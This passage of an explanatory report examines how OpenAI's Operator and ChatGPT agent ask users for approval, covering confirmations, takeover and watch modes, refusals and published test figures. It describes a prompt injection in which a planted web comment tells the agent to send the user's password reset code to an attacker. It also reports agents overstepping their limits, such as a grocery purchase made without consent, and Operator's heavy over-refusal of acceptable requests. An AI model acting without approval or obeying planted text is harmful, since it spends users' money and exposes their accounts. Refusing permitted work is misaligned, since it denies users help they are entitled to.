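# How OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent ask for approval before they act

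## What Operator and ChatGPT agent are, and the risk in letting them act

Operator and ChatGPT agent were products of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Both used a web browser on a person's behalf. The user typed a request, such as ordering groceries or booking a restaurant table, and the software opened the websites, filled in the forms and pressed the buttons. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT agent that July. It has since retired both, but its newer products do the same kind of work and can also press the wrong button.

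One of OpenAI's responses to this risk was a pause it calls a confirmation. Before the agent sent an email or placed an order, it was supposed to tell the user what it was about to do and wait for approval. Much of the published evidence on confirmations comes from OpenAI's system cards, which are reports a developer publishes with a model or product on its risks, safeguards and test results. The developer writes the card and picks the tests, so the figures are a company's account of its own product.

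### How a browser agent works

Operator used websites built for people, without the APIs through which programs usually send each other commands. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a model, the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), that looks at screenshots of a browser and acts with a mouse and keyboard.

The agent works in a loop. The system takes a screenshot of the browser window and passes it to the model. The model compares the screenshot with the request and with what it has done so far, then chooses a next step, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The browser carries out that step, and the system takes a new screenshot. This continues until the agent finishes, gets stuck and hands control back to the user, or reaches a step where it should ask for approval.

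OpenAI trained CUA for this in two ways, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). Supervised learning, in which a model imitates worked examples, taught it to read a screen and click the right button. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for those that succeed, taught it to reason, correct its errors and cope when a page behaved unexpectedly.

CUA almost always read text from screenshots, even when it could have copied and pasted, and it misread long random-looking strings. In one of OpenAI's tests, it found the right page for an Ebola virus genome in all ten attempts but never reported the genome's first 60 letters correctly. A similar error in a delivery address could send a parcel to a stranger.

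Small errors also add up over a long task. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent, a 30-step task would run without an error only about 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30). An agent that corrects some of its errors will do better, but it still has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot answering one question.

### The products since January 2025

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. At launch, CUA was built on GPT-4o, a general model that handles images as well as text. On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a version built on o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The two versions appear in later test tables as "Operator 4o" and "Operator o3".

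ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined Operator's remote browser with deep research, an OpenAI tool that reads many sources and writes a report. It also had a terminal for running code and connectors to outside accounts such as Google Drive. According to the release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got it first, and Enterprise and Edu customers followed on 8 August. OpenAI also announced there that the separate Operator site would close "in the coming weeks", and it has since closed.

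OpenAI began building computer use into its general models with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On 9 July 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes as an agent that can work on a project for hours across a person's apps, files and browser. On the same day OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Atlas, its web browser, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*.

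OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent itself with little publicity. In early June 2026 a help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, still explained how to switch agent mode on. By mid-July subscribers were complaining on OpenAI's forum, in a thread headed *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, that the option had vanished and that ChatGPT Work could not replace it. One of them found that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login. By early September a notice at the top of the help page said that ChatGPT agent "is no longer available" and directed readers to ChatGPT Work. By then Work could sign in to some websites, a feature that OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date to 25 August.

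In late 2026, then, someone who wants what Operator did will find it under several names:

- The nearest successor is the "cloud browser" in ChatGPT Work, which runs on a remote computer and keeps going after the user closes the laptop.
- The ChatGPT desktop app has a browser of its own, in which, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* puts it, user and ChatGPT "can see the same page".
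- A feature for whole computers, which OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes, lets ChatGPT click and type in the desktop apps a user allows.
- Since 29 September some subscribers have also had "dots", agents that carry on with a person's errands between conversations.

ChatGPT still asks for approval, although the names Operator and ChatGPT agent are no longer in use. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation in the chat before a booking or a payment. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI went further for purchases by dots and introduced ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, explains that the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorizes the payment by face or fingerprint. The agent never gets the real card number. A payment through Wallet therefore seems to depend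 on a check outside the model, as well as on the model asking for confirmation.

### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, and the reader can check or ignore it first. A browser agent can act on its own mistake, placing an order or emailing a colleague before the user notices the error.

OpenAI's Operator card uses the example of buying a pair of shoes. The purchase is the "task", and the "actions" are its steps: searching for shoes, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. These steps carry very different risks. A bad search wastes a few seconds, and shoes of the wrong size can be removed from the basket. Completing the purchase spends money and starts a delivery, so if the order is wrong, the user has to go through the retailer's returns process.

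An agent may make a mistake well before the click that causes harm. For example, it may pick the wrong size, then carry out the next ten steps correctly, including the click on "buy". Asking the user for approval just before the purchase gives them a chance to catch all the earlier errors at once, while they are still easy to fix. This works only if the agent shows the size and the user checks it.

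OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do, to the user or to others, and by how easily someone could undo it. Ordering the wrong shoes does little harm and is easy to undo. The card's examples range from a typo in a sent email to a large transfer to the wrong party. Many errors fall between these, and some involve no obvious final click. In the card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI worries that an agent could type personal details into an online form when the user never meant to share them.

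### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks according to whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned", meaning roughly at odds with what a well-meaning user wants.

A user may ask for something harmful. The card's example is an order for regulated chemicals. Confirmations don't help here, because the user who wants the chemicals would simply approve the order. OpenAI instead trained the model to refuse such requests, blocked certain websites and reserved the right to act against accounts that broke its rules.

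The model may make mistakes even when everyone means well. It might buy the wrong product, or send an email to the wrong recipient, as Operator did in one of OpenAI's early trials. Confirmations are mainly meant to address this harm, and OpenAI wrote that it reduced the risk of such mistakes "primarily through confirmations". Only the user can recognise such a mistake, because they know what they asked for, and a clear question at the right moment lets them see it.

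A hostile website can attack the agent through prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file written to make the agent follow someone other than its user. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the words on the page as input, and has to determine which to obey. In an example from the ChatGPT agent help page, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check the calendar and recent emails. On a website, the agent encounters a planted comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. OpenAI expected such attacks to do more damage with ChatGPT agent than with its earlier products because the new agent had access to more tools at once.

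Confirmations are a second line of defense against hostile websites. The first is training the model to ignore planted instructions and using a separate monitor to look for them. In the Operator card, OpenAI describes confirmations and its other safeguards against mistakes as "speed bumps for potential attackers", a modest claim that is probably right. If an attacker's instruction leads to a step that needs approval, the user has a chance to refuse. But this works only if the agent still asks after it has begun to follow the attacker's instructions, and if the user notices that something is wrong.

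Model mistakes and attacks by hostile websites overlap. OpenAI introduces prompt injection as a category of model mistake, since an agent that obeys a planted comment has also misjudged what its user wants. That may be why OpenAI's table of safeguards for ChatGPT agent lists confirmations against both risks. The table does not list them for harmful requests.

In the same table, OpenAI lists ordinary mistakes and the risk that the agent "fails to get user confirmation when it should". For the two together, it names confirmations and watch mode as remedies. Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops paying attention. Confirmations can hardly help when the agent fails to ask for one, so on sites without watch mode the user may not notice the failure until the damage is done. OpenAI trained the models in Operator and ChatGPT agent to ask, but training does not guarantee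 that they will. In the launch post, the company wrote only that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action.

### Recall and precision

OpenAI measures the agent's recall, which is the share of cases requiring approval in which the agent asked for it. A related measure, precision, is the share of the agent's requests for approval that were warranted. Both measures also apply to alarms of any kind, including those from a monitor that looks for prompt injections.

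Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week, and 20 of them need approval. It asks before 18 of those 20, and also before 72 actions that don't need approval, such as opening a page or sorting a list by price.

- Recall = 18 / 20 = 90%
- Precision = 18 / (18 + 72) = 20%

The agent asked about nearly every action that mattered, but four out of five of its questions wasted the user's time. If it asked before every one of the 1,000 actions, it would have perfect recall and a precision of 2%, and nobody would put up with it for long. Asking only once all week, before a payment, would give it perfect precision but a recall of 5%.

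A developer can therefore easily get high recall by making the agent ask users for approval very often. A figure of 90% also doesn't show which two of the 20 actions the agent took without asking. They might be two deleted calendar entries or two payments.

OpenAI published recall but not precision for confirmations, both in Operator's system card and in ChatGPT agent's system card six months later. It published both measures for the monitor that watched Operator's screen for prompt injections.

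## Which actions require the user's approval

OpenAI has described its rules on approval in system cards, help pages and advice to developers, and a security researcher obtained a shorter version from Operator itself. The rules describe when an agent was supposed to ask for approval, not how often it did, though the system cards also report test results.

### Grading tasks and actions

OpenAI graded Operator's tasks and actions by possible harm and ease of reversal, and the grades lead to three kinds of behavior:

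- The agent acts without asking. If the user wants shoes, it can search, compare pages and go to the checkout on its own.
- The agent asks first. OpenAI wanted approval for actions such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.
- The agent declines. OpenAI barred Operator from some tasks altogether because it judged the risk too great, for example buying or selling stocks.

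The agent asks for approval mainly based on the grades for actions, and declines requests mainly based on the grades for tasks. OpenAI does not explain this split, but it makes sense because clicking "Confirm" is the same action on a broker's site as on a shoe shop's, and only the user's goal shows how much is at stake.

OpenAI counted completing a financial transaction among the "critical" actions that need approval in ChatGPT agent, but it trained the agent to refuse financial account transfers. Read literally, these rules would let a user approve a $900 laptop but not a $20 transfer to a friend, so the amount can't be the only criterion. A likely reason is that a buyer can often return goods, whereas money sent to the wrong account can be hard to recover.

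OpenAI's list of critical actions for ChatGPT agent includes changing who can open a document in cloud storage, along with payments and high-stakes messages. In an early trial of Operator, OpenAI counted a mistake as easily reversed if someone could undo it within a few minutes. A change to document access would meet that standard because the owner can change it back in seconds, but a stranger may have copied the file in the meantime. Including such changes on the list suggests that OpenAI considered whether the user could undo the harm as well as the setting.

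OpenAI's test set covered 20 categories of risky action, but the Operator card names only a few of them and contains no table of grades. Outsiders therefore can't look up how OpenAI graded accepting a meeting invitation, for example.

### The extracted system prompt

Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages, gives a more concrete version of the rule. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy within days of the launch, and Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quoted its main passages. The text was extracted, not published by OpenAI. A fuller copy, posted online as *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, includes the date 24 January 2025 and an identical paragraph on confirmations. The match is some evidence that the wording is accurate, though both copies may come from a single extraction.

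Under this prompt, Operator had to ask for approval before "the final step of any task with external side effects". The prompt's examples are purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. The list ends in "etc.", so Operator had to judge which similar actions also needed approval. The prompt does not define "external side effects", but the examples suggest lasting changes outside the conversation.

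Under the same rule, Operator was not supposed to ask for approval before "adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps", even as a precaution.

According to the fuller copy, Operator should not request passwords or card numbers unless absolutely necessary, and should then have the user enter them in takeover mode, in which the user controls the browser. The user also had to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Operator had to ask before following any instruction it found in an email or on a web page.

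Willison thought the prompt worked better as documentation than any of the official sources. It is more useful than the system card on confirmations because it names a step that doesn't need one. Both place the request for approval after the preparation and before the action itself. In one of the card's examples, a user wants to email a request for a password reset, and Operator writes the message before asking whether to send it. In another, Operator selects all the emails under a Gmail label and then asks whether to delete them.

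### How the wording has changed

According to the system cards for both Operator and ChatGPT agent, the agent should ask the user "before finalizing actions that affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The rule in the extracted prompt is similar, but it ties the question to the last step of a task rather than to an action.

The difference matters when one task has several effects. If a user asks the agent to email ten clients, a literal reading of the prompt would require it to ask for approval only before the tenth email, after it has sent the other nine. Under the cards' wording, it would have to ask before each email. OpenAI probably wanted neither result, and it later advised developers to group several risky actions into one question if the actions are imminent and well defined.

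On the help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI promised confirmations for "high-impact actions" without defining the term. The help page for the cloud browser, ChatGPT agent's nearest successor, is more specific. In the late November 2026 version, OpenAI describes actions that could be "hard to reverse" or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment, and gives confirming a booking and making a payment as examples.

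As written, this is narrower than the 2025 rule. Moving a file, for example, changes the state of the world, but the user can usually move it back. The page also suggests updating records in accounting software as a task for ChatGPT. The extracted prompt includes "editing data" in the actions the agent should ask about, but the current wording would require it to ask only if the edit was hard to reverse or committed the user to something. The new wording does not show that the agent now asks less often.

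In the cloud browser, ChatGPT also asks by default for permission to open a new site. The user can turn this question off for one site or for all of them (which OpenAI advises against). Even if ChatGPT has permission to open a shop's website, the user still has to approve any purchase there.

OpenAI gives its most detailed guidance to developers who build their own agents on its models and who, since GPT-5.4, can set the approval policy themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Computer use* recommended three levels of control. The user must carry out some steps themselves, the agent must always ask immediately before others, and for the rest, permission in the user's original request can be enough. OpenAI kept these levels in its November 2026 guidance. They are recommendations to other companies, so they don't prove that ChatGPT behaves the same way, but they are the best available guide to how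 OpenAI now thinks about particular actions.

| Action | Operator prompt quoted by Willison | Developer guidance from OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | Ask | Ask |
| Sending a message | Ask | Ask |
| Deleting data | Ask | Ask |
| Moving files | Ask | No new question if the request already allowed it |
| Changing a password | Ask, as part of "managing accounts" | The user carries out the final step |
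| Solving a CAPTCHA | The user does it | Ask |
| Typing sensitive data into a form | Not named | Ask, unless the user already approved that specific use |
| Adding items to a cart | Don't ask | Not named |

Both sets of rules require the agent to ask before making a purchase, sending a message or deleting something. The largest change is that the later guidance accepts permission given in advance for some actions, which the extracted passage on confirmations does not provide for. If a user writes "move last year's invoices into the archive folder", the agent can now do it without asking again. It must still ask before making a purchase, even if the user requested it.

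Responsibility for CAPTCHAs has shifted from the user to the agent. For the first Operator model, OpenAI's post on the Computer-Using Agent described CAPTCHAs and login details as cases in which the model seeks confirmation, while the extracted prompt had the user take over.

Sharing personal information has also become more prominent in OpenAI's approval rules. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists it, along with purchases and deletions, among the sensitive activities that require confirmation in the app's browser.

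### A grocery order, step by step

Suppose a user writes to Operator: "Order the ingredients for a lasagne from my usual store, for delivery this evening." Under the extracted rule, the order would go roughly like this:

1. The agent opens the store's website and searches for pasta, mince, tomatoes and ricotta. It does not ask, because searching changes nothing outside the browser.
2. The store wants a login. The agent hands over the browser and the user types the password. The user is supplying something here, not approving an action.
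3. The agent fills the cart. The rule tells it not to ask. The store has no ricotta, so the agent picks mascarpone, and even this swap needs no question yet.
4. The agent chooses a delivery slot and the address stored in the account. These are intermediate steps, so it does not ask.
5. The agent reaches the page with the total and the "Place order" button. **Here it must ask.**
6. The user objects to the mascarpone. The agent changes the cart and asks again, because the user has not approved the new order.
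7. The user approves, and the agent places the order.
8. An hour later the store emails to offer a different brand of mince. Accepting would change the order, and the suggestion comes from an email, so the agent has two reasons to ask.

In a reported case in 2025, Operator skipped the question at step 5 and bought groceries without the user's consent.

The extracted prompt does not specify what the question should contain. "Should I place the order?" would satisfy it, but the user might never learn about the mascarpone. The later, stricter guidance to developers requires the agent to explain the action, the risk and how it will apply the data or the change. On the July 2026 help page for the cloud browser, OpenAI also told users what to check before they approve: the website and recipient, the item or service, the date, any price or account changes, and the proposed action. For the lasagne,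 a useful question would give the store, the items, the swap, the address, the delivery time and the total.

### Four hard cases

The lasagne order is an easy case because it ends in one clearly marked button. The next four cases are this report's analysis, not OpenAI's examples. They apply OpenAI's wording to tasks where the last step is harder to find or matters less.

The first is **typing personal data into a form without submitting it.** An agent collecting insurance quotes might enter the user's date of birth and medical history, then stop before "Submit". The extracted rule allows this without approval because typing is an intermediate step. But a web page can send text to its owner as it is typed, for instance to suggest an address or record an abandoned form. If the agent asks only before submitting, the site may already have the data when the user refuses.

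OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive data into a form "counts as transmission", and so does opening a web address that contains the data. The agent should therefore ask before it types the data, unless the user has already approved that specific use. A user who supplied an address for a grocery delivery has arguably approved entering it for that order, but a user who let the agent read their medical records for some other purpose has not approved typing them into a form.

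With one-click purchase, the store keeps the user's card and address on file, and clicking "Buy now" on the product page completes the purchase. The rule therefore requires the agent to ask before clicking. The agent may still fail to ask, because it has to tell similar buttons apart from a screenshot. If it mistakes "Buy now" for "Add to cart", it will apply the exemption for carts. Even if it does ask, the user has less to review, since no checkout page has shown the address, delivery fee and total. A careful agent would add the item to the cart and ask at the checkout instead.

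"Editing data" is on the extracted list of actions that need approval. The agent is supposed to ask before the final step, but a document that saves automatically may not have one. This hardly matters for a private email draft, because nobody else sees it and the agent can ask before sending. In a shared budget, however, colleagues may see a changed figure immediately, without anyone clicking "Save".

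The risk grades are a better guide here than the final-step rule, because a change can do damage without any step that looks like a checkout. The agent could ask before its first edit to anything other people rely on, or work on a copy and ask before replacing the original. Operator made a comparable mistake in OpenAI's early trial, when it twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

The grades and the written rules seem to conflict on bookings with free cancellation. If a hotel lets guests cancel without charge until the day before, a wrong booking does little harm and takes a minute to undo, which suggests acting without asking. But the extracted prompt lists appointments among the actions that need approval, and the current help page lists confirming a booking.

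The written rules seem the better guide. Free cancellation helps only a user who notices the mistake before the deadline, and someone who never saw the booking details may not check them. A mistaken booking can also keep the hotel from selling the room to someone else, and OpenAI counts harm to others in its grading. By comparison, asking for approval takes the user a few seconds.

### Should the agent ask only at the last step?

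The obvious advantage is fewer interruptions. A lasagne might need a dozen items, and an agent that asked about each one would save the user little work. Unnecessary questions cause longer delays when the user is away, because the cloud browser pauses for confirmation. A question about pasta at noon could hold up the order until the evening.

Asking for approval late also gives the user more information to judge by. Someone who approved an order before the cart was full would not know the total price, and the store might not yet have offered a delivery slot. OpenAI similarly advised developers that the "safest default" is to have the agent do as much safe work as possible, then pause exactly when the next action would create external risk.

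This argument depends on the earlier steps being safe. In the insurance example they are not, because the agent discloses information as it types. An agent may also open an account with a new store before checkout, or leave a box ticked that signs the user up for marketing emails. The final page may show the groceries and the price but not the new account or the email sign-up. OpenAI's guidance to developers addresses part of the problem by including subscriptions to notifications among the actions that always need separate approval.

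Another objection is that the rule works only if the agent recognises the last step. On an unfamiliar site, "Continue" might open a summary or place the order. If the agent wrongly expects a summary, it places the order without making the one request for approval that the rule requires.

Newer models can return several actions at once, so one batch might include both entering the delivery address and clicking to place the order. In November 2026, OpenAI told developers to stop such a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. It also told them to enforce the rules in their own software, because instructions to the model don't replace such controls.

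Asking for approval late in a task works well for payments and most deletions, because one identifiable click usually causes the harm, but it works badly for personal information, which can leak at any point. OpenAI's advice to developers accounts for this. It says the agent should still wait until the risky step to ask, but it counts typing sensitive data as a risky step. The agent therefore has to recognise sensitive data as well as the final button, and the same street address may be harmless on one site and private on another.

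## Takeover mode, watch mode and refusals

When OpenAI launched Operator, it listed three safeguards besides asking the user for confirmation. The user could take over the browser for sensitive steps, the software could require the user to keep watching, and the model could refuse the task.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who acts | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover mode | A login, payment details or a CAPTCHA | The user, in the agent's browser | Nothing published |
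| Watch mode | The user leaves or goes inactive on a sensitive site | The software pauses the agent | Nothing published |
| Proactive refusal | A lawful task that OpenAI considers too risky | The model declines | Share of such tasks refused |

For takeover and watch mode, then, the evidence consists of OpenAI's descriptions and a little outside testing.

### Takeover mode

OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for the steps in the table, and the user could also take control at any other time. OpenAI promised that Operator "does not collect or screenshot" what users entered while they were in control.

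An agent that works from screenshots needs something like takeover mode, because whatever appears in the browser window normally goes to the model. In ChatGPT agent, the screenshots also stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI allowed itself up to 90 days after that to remove them from its systems. The browser ran on a remote computer, so users had no practical way to check OpenAI's promise about takeover mode.

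The model had to recognise when to hand over, and the Operator system card gives no figure for how often it did. In one of the card's tests, OpenAI gave the model an email address and password for a DNA supplier's website and asked it to report a sentence from the upload page. The model logged in by itself and reported the sentence in all ten attempts. OpenAI ran this test before adding its safeguards, so the result does not show that takeover mode failed. It does suggest that the handover depended on training, since nothing prevented the model from typing a password it had.

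Takeover worked much the same way in ChatGPT agent. At a login page, the agent paused and prompted the user, who chose "Take over browser" from a menu, signed in and returned control. The agent then tried to continue where it had stopped, although OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes had to restart the run or ask again. The company advised users to enter passwords this way and never in a chat message.

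This protected the password but not the account. Once the user had signed in to Gmail and returned control, the screenshots resumed and the agent could read the inbox and write emails. The browser also kept its cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors, so a later task could begin with the user already signed in. OpenAI recommended clearing the browser's data after sensitive sessions.

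For payments, takeover could partly serve as confirmation, because a user who enters a card number at the checkout sees the order and may well press the final button too. But if the shop already has the card on file, the agent has no reason to hand over the browser, and the confirmation question may be the only check before the purchase.

ChatGPT Work started without takeover mode, and in August 2026 OpenAI added a different way to sign in. The agent stops at the login page and shows the user a separate form for the username and password. What the user types goes directly to the remote browser, and OpenAI says the model can't see it. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that the form also works with password managers.

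Before the form appears, a second model checks for signs of phishing, meaning a fake page built to steal passwords. OpenAI had not described such a check for takeover mode. The check matters because an agent can follow a bad link and then ask its user to sign in, and the user may trust the page because the agent chose it. Users can also inspect the address and the live page before typing anything.

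The session still stays open after the task. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the browser saves cookies instead of the username and password, and users can clear them for one site or for all. Takeover remains in the cloud browser mainly for when ChatGPT gets stuck on a task, though users can also request it.

### Watch mode

In Operator, watch mode required the user to supervise the agent on websites where a mistake could do more harm. OpenAI gave email as an example because Operator might accidentally share sensitive information there, and the launch post added financial services. If the user became inactive or navigated away, the software paused the agent, and the user could return and resume the task.

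A user who is watching may be able to stop the agent from sending an email without asking, but has to act quickly because the agent does not pause before sending the way it would for a confirmation.

Watch mode lasted longer in ChatGPT agent. When the agent used its visual browser in a "sensitive context", such as a logged-in email or bank account, OpenAI kept watch mode on "for the rest of the trajectory", meaning until that run ended. If the agent read a user's email and then went to a restaurant's website, the user had to keep watching there too. This makes sense because the agent could still type something from the emails into the restaurant's booking form.

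OpenAI's description of watch mode covers only the visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also read email through a connector, without opening the email website, and OpenAI did not say that this would start watch mode. A user might therefore have had to supervise the agent when it read a message in the browser but not when it read the same message through the connector.

OpenAI also listed watch mode among its safeguards against users who ask for something harmful. Such users would be happy to watch, but OpenAI may have listed it because having to stay with each task makes it harder to run many at once. Watching also gives a hostile website less chance to misuse the agent unnoticed.

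The next version appeared in October 2025 in Atlas, OpenAI's now-retired browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) says that the agent would pause on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions" to make sure the user was watching. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said a day later that the browser would alert the user that the site was sensitive, and that the agent would work only while its tab was active.

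Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted this description and tried watch mode on GitHub and an online bank. Neither site seemed to trigger it, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application.

This was one person's quick trial on two sites, and GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list. Willison had also switched applications rather than tabs, so Atlas may still have counted the tab as active. The bank result is harder to explain, because OpenAI had named financial institutions as its example and Stuckey had promised an alert. The trial shows that users could not assume watch mode was on just because a site was sensitive, though it doesn't show how often watch mode failed.

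OpenAI still described the feature in 2026, in OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

#### Presence and attention

Watch mode checks whether the user is present, but a user can be present without paying attention. Software can detect an open tab or recent mouse movement, but neither shows whether the user has noticed the wrong name in the "To" field. Willison compared watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the steering wheel, which a driver can do while thinking about something else.

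Agents were also slow enough to make watching tedious. OpenAI estimated that most ChatGPT agent tasks took 5 to 30 minutes. Futurism described the Atlas agent taking 10 minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart and 16 minutes to look for flights. Users save little time if they watch the whole task, and they may miss an important click if they look away even briefly.

OpenAI published no test of whether watch mode came on when it should, or of whether the people watching caught mistakes. Testing whether people catch mistakes would need human participants, because a test of the model alone can't show what a bored user will notice.

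The cloud browser is built for unattended use and keeps working after the user has left. OpenAI does not mention watch mode on its help page. If the agent fails to ask before making a booking, there may be nobody at the screen to notice.

OpenAI still recommends supervision in some settings. In its guidance on computer use in Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI tells people to "stay present for sensitive flows". The same guidance describes a mode in which Codex can temporarily unlock a Mac and work while the screens are covered. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again. This protects the computer from passers-by, but the owner can't follow the work on a covered screen.

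### When the user doesn't answer

The safeguards above rely on the agent waiting when the user is away. However, ChatGPT agent can "move forward automatically in some cases" if the user gives no feedback, according to the MIT AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents. The index rates the agent's autonomy at levels 2 to 4. It assigns level 2 because the user and the agent can hand control to each other, level 3 because the agent can seek the user's feedback, and level 4 because it can sometimes proceed without that feedback.

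The entry doesn't list these cases. According to the entry, certain tasks, such as checking out the items in a cart, need user input, so it isn't evidence that the agent treated silence as permission to buy. Most likely, the agent could proceed after an unanswered question about details. For example, when asked to book dinner, it might ask whether the user prefers seven or eight o'clock, get no reply and choose seven, but it should still stop before making the booking.

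Such a guess can cause trouble later if the agent leaves it out when asking for confirmation. For example, a user who is only asked "Shall I book the table?" isn't told that the agent chose the time. The entry summarises the product's documented features and includes no experiment on this point, so it can't show how often ChatGPT agent proceeded without an answer.

### Refusing risky but lawful tasks

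OpenAI judged some lawful tasks too risky for the agent even with the user's approval. Operator was supposed to decline bank transactions, for example, and high-stakes decisions such as those on job applications. OpenAI's term for declining such tasks was "proactive refusals".

OpenAI reported that Operator refused such tasks with a recall of 94%, meaning it failed to refuse about six in every hundred. The test tasks were synthetically generated, not taken from real use. The card does not include the number of tasks or examples of any that the model wrongly accepted.

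For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published a narrower test of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers between accounts, and compared all three models:

- Operator 4o: 92% refused
- Operator o3: 98% refused
- ChatGPT agent: 89% refused

ChatGPT agent, the newest product, did worst. It accepted 11% of the tasks it should have refused, compared with 2% for Operator o3, the version it replaced. OpenAI gave no explanation alongside the figures and again did not report the number of tasks. If each model had been tested on 100 tasks, the nine-point gap between ChatGPT agent and Operator o3 would probably not be due to chance, but the three-point gap between ChatGPT agent and Operator 4o easily could be.

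OpenAI also checked whether ChatGPT agent would refuse to make decisions about housing, employment or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. The agent passed all ten manual tests, but an agent that failed one time in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10).

#### Refusing too much

A model can score 100% on these tests by refusing everything, so its over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests it declines, also matters. OpenAI admitted that it had tuned the first Operator to be especially cautious. On a standard set of ChatGPT requests, Operator avoided over-refusal only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. These were chatbot requests, so the gap does not show how often Operator refused ordinary browser tasks.

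In May 2025, *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported results from a test closer to Operator's actual work. Over-refusals fell from 0.30 with the 4o version to 0.13 with the o3 version, while refusals of illicit activities and of prohibited financial activities rose from 97% to 100%. The o3 version seems better at telling acceptable requests from harmful ones, because a model that was simply more willing to help would have refused fewer of both.

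The over-refusal figures come from OpenAI's table on harmful tasks. They don't measure how often Operator declined a harmless request, such as looking up a branch's opening hours, because it resembled a bank transfer. OpenAI gave no comparable over-refusal rate beside ChatGPT agent's 89%, so readers can't tell whether the lower figure came with fewer unnecessary refusals.

### When a refusal fails

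If a user asks ChatGPT agent to move $2,000 from a savings account to a landlord, the agent should decline at once. If it doesn't, it opens the bank's website, where the user takes over to sign in and watch mode should turn on. The agent then fills in the transfer form. It should ask for approval before the final click, because a transfer is also a financial transaction, and OpenAI graded actions separately from tasks.

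OpenAI reported that this second barrier worked every time in its test, with ChatGPT agent asking before 100% of financial transactions. Multiplying the two failure rates (11% × 0%) still gives too optimistic an estimate of how often a transfer would go through without approval. OpenAI does not say whether the test included any transfers that the agent should have refused, and the transactions may have been mostly purchases. The two failures may also be related, because a model that misunderstands a bank's website could fail to recognize both what the task is and what the button does.

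Even when the agent does ask for confirmation, the user is less protected than if it had refused the task, because a refusal would prevent it from entering a wrong account number at all. The user has to catch any such error before confirming, and it may be a single digit in a long string. The first Operator model often misread long strings.

Confirmations do not stop the agent from completing some tasks. If an employer asks which of two applicants to reject and the agent fails to refuse, it may answer with a name. The confirmation rule does not apply because the agent has not sent anything or changed anything on a website, and the employer can act on the answer immediately. The agent would have to ask for approval only if it then acted on the decision, such as by emailing the rejected applicant.

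## How the models were trained to ask

To ask for approval at the right moment, an agent has to recognise from a screenshot that the rule covers its next click, then stop instead of finishing the task. OpenAI trained its models to do this but has described the training only in outline.

### Training in 2025

OpenAI trained the first Operator model on public data, mostly standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls, and on demonstrations in which human trainers solved tasks on a computer.

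These demonstrations and the reinforcement learning that OpenAI also used would teach a model to ask only if OpenAI designed them to. People who demonstrate how to order groceries normally order them without asking first, and a reward for finished tasks favors clicking "Place order" over waiting for an answer. Even if the demonstrations included some questions, these would be rare. In a 30-step order with one step that needs approval, a model that never asks still makes the right choice at 29 steps, or 97% of them.

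The Operator card suggests that OpenAI added confirmation requests after building an early version of Operator. OpenAI's staff first tested a version without safeguards, and the company then added some before giving outside testers access. OpenAI also counted ordinary mistakes in an "unmitigated" model but measured confirmations in a "post-mitigation" one. The card doesn't explain whether the difference between the two models came from further training, written instructions or both. The extracted system prompt shows that Operator had written instructions on confirmations in January 2025, but not how OpenAI had trained the model.

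In May 2025, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the o3 version of Operator, meaning that it trained an existing model further on specialised examples. These included datasets designed to teach the model "our decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals". This is OpenAI's clearest public statement about how it trained Operator to ask for approval. The version that OpenAI offered to outside developers stayed on GPT-4o, so it did not include this training.

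For ChatGPT agent, two months later, OpenAI reported only that it had trained the model to ask, not how.

### How examples can teach a boundary

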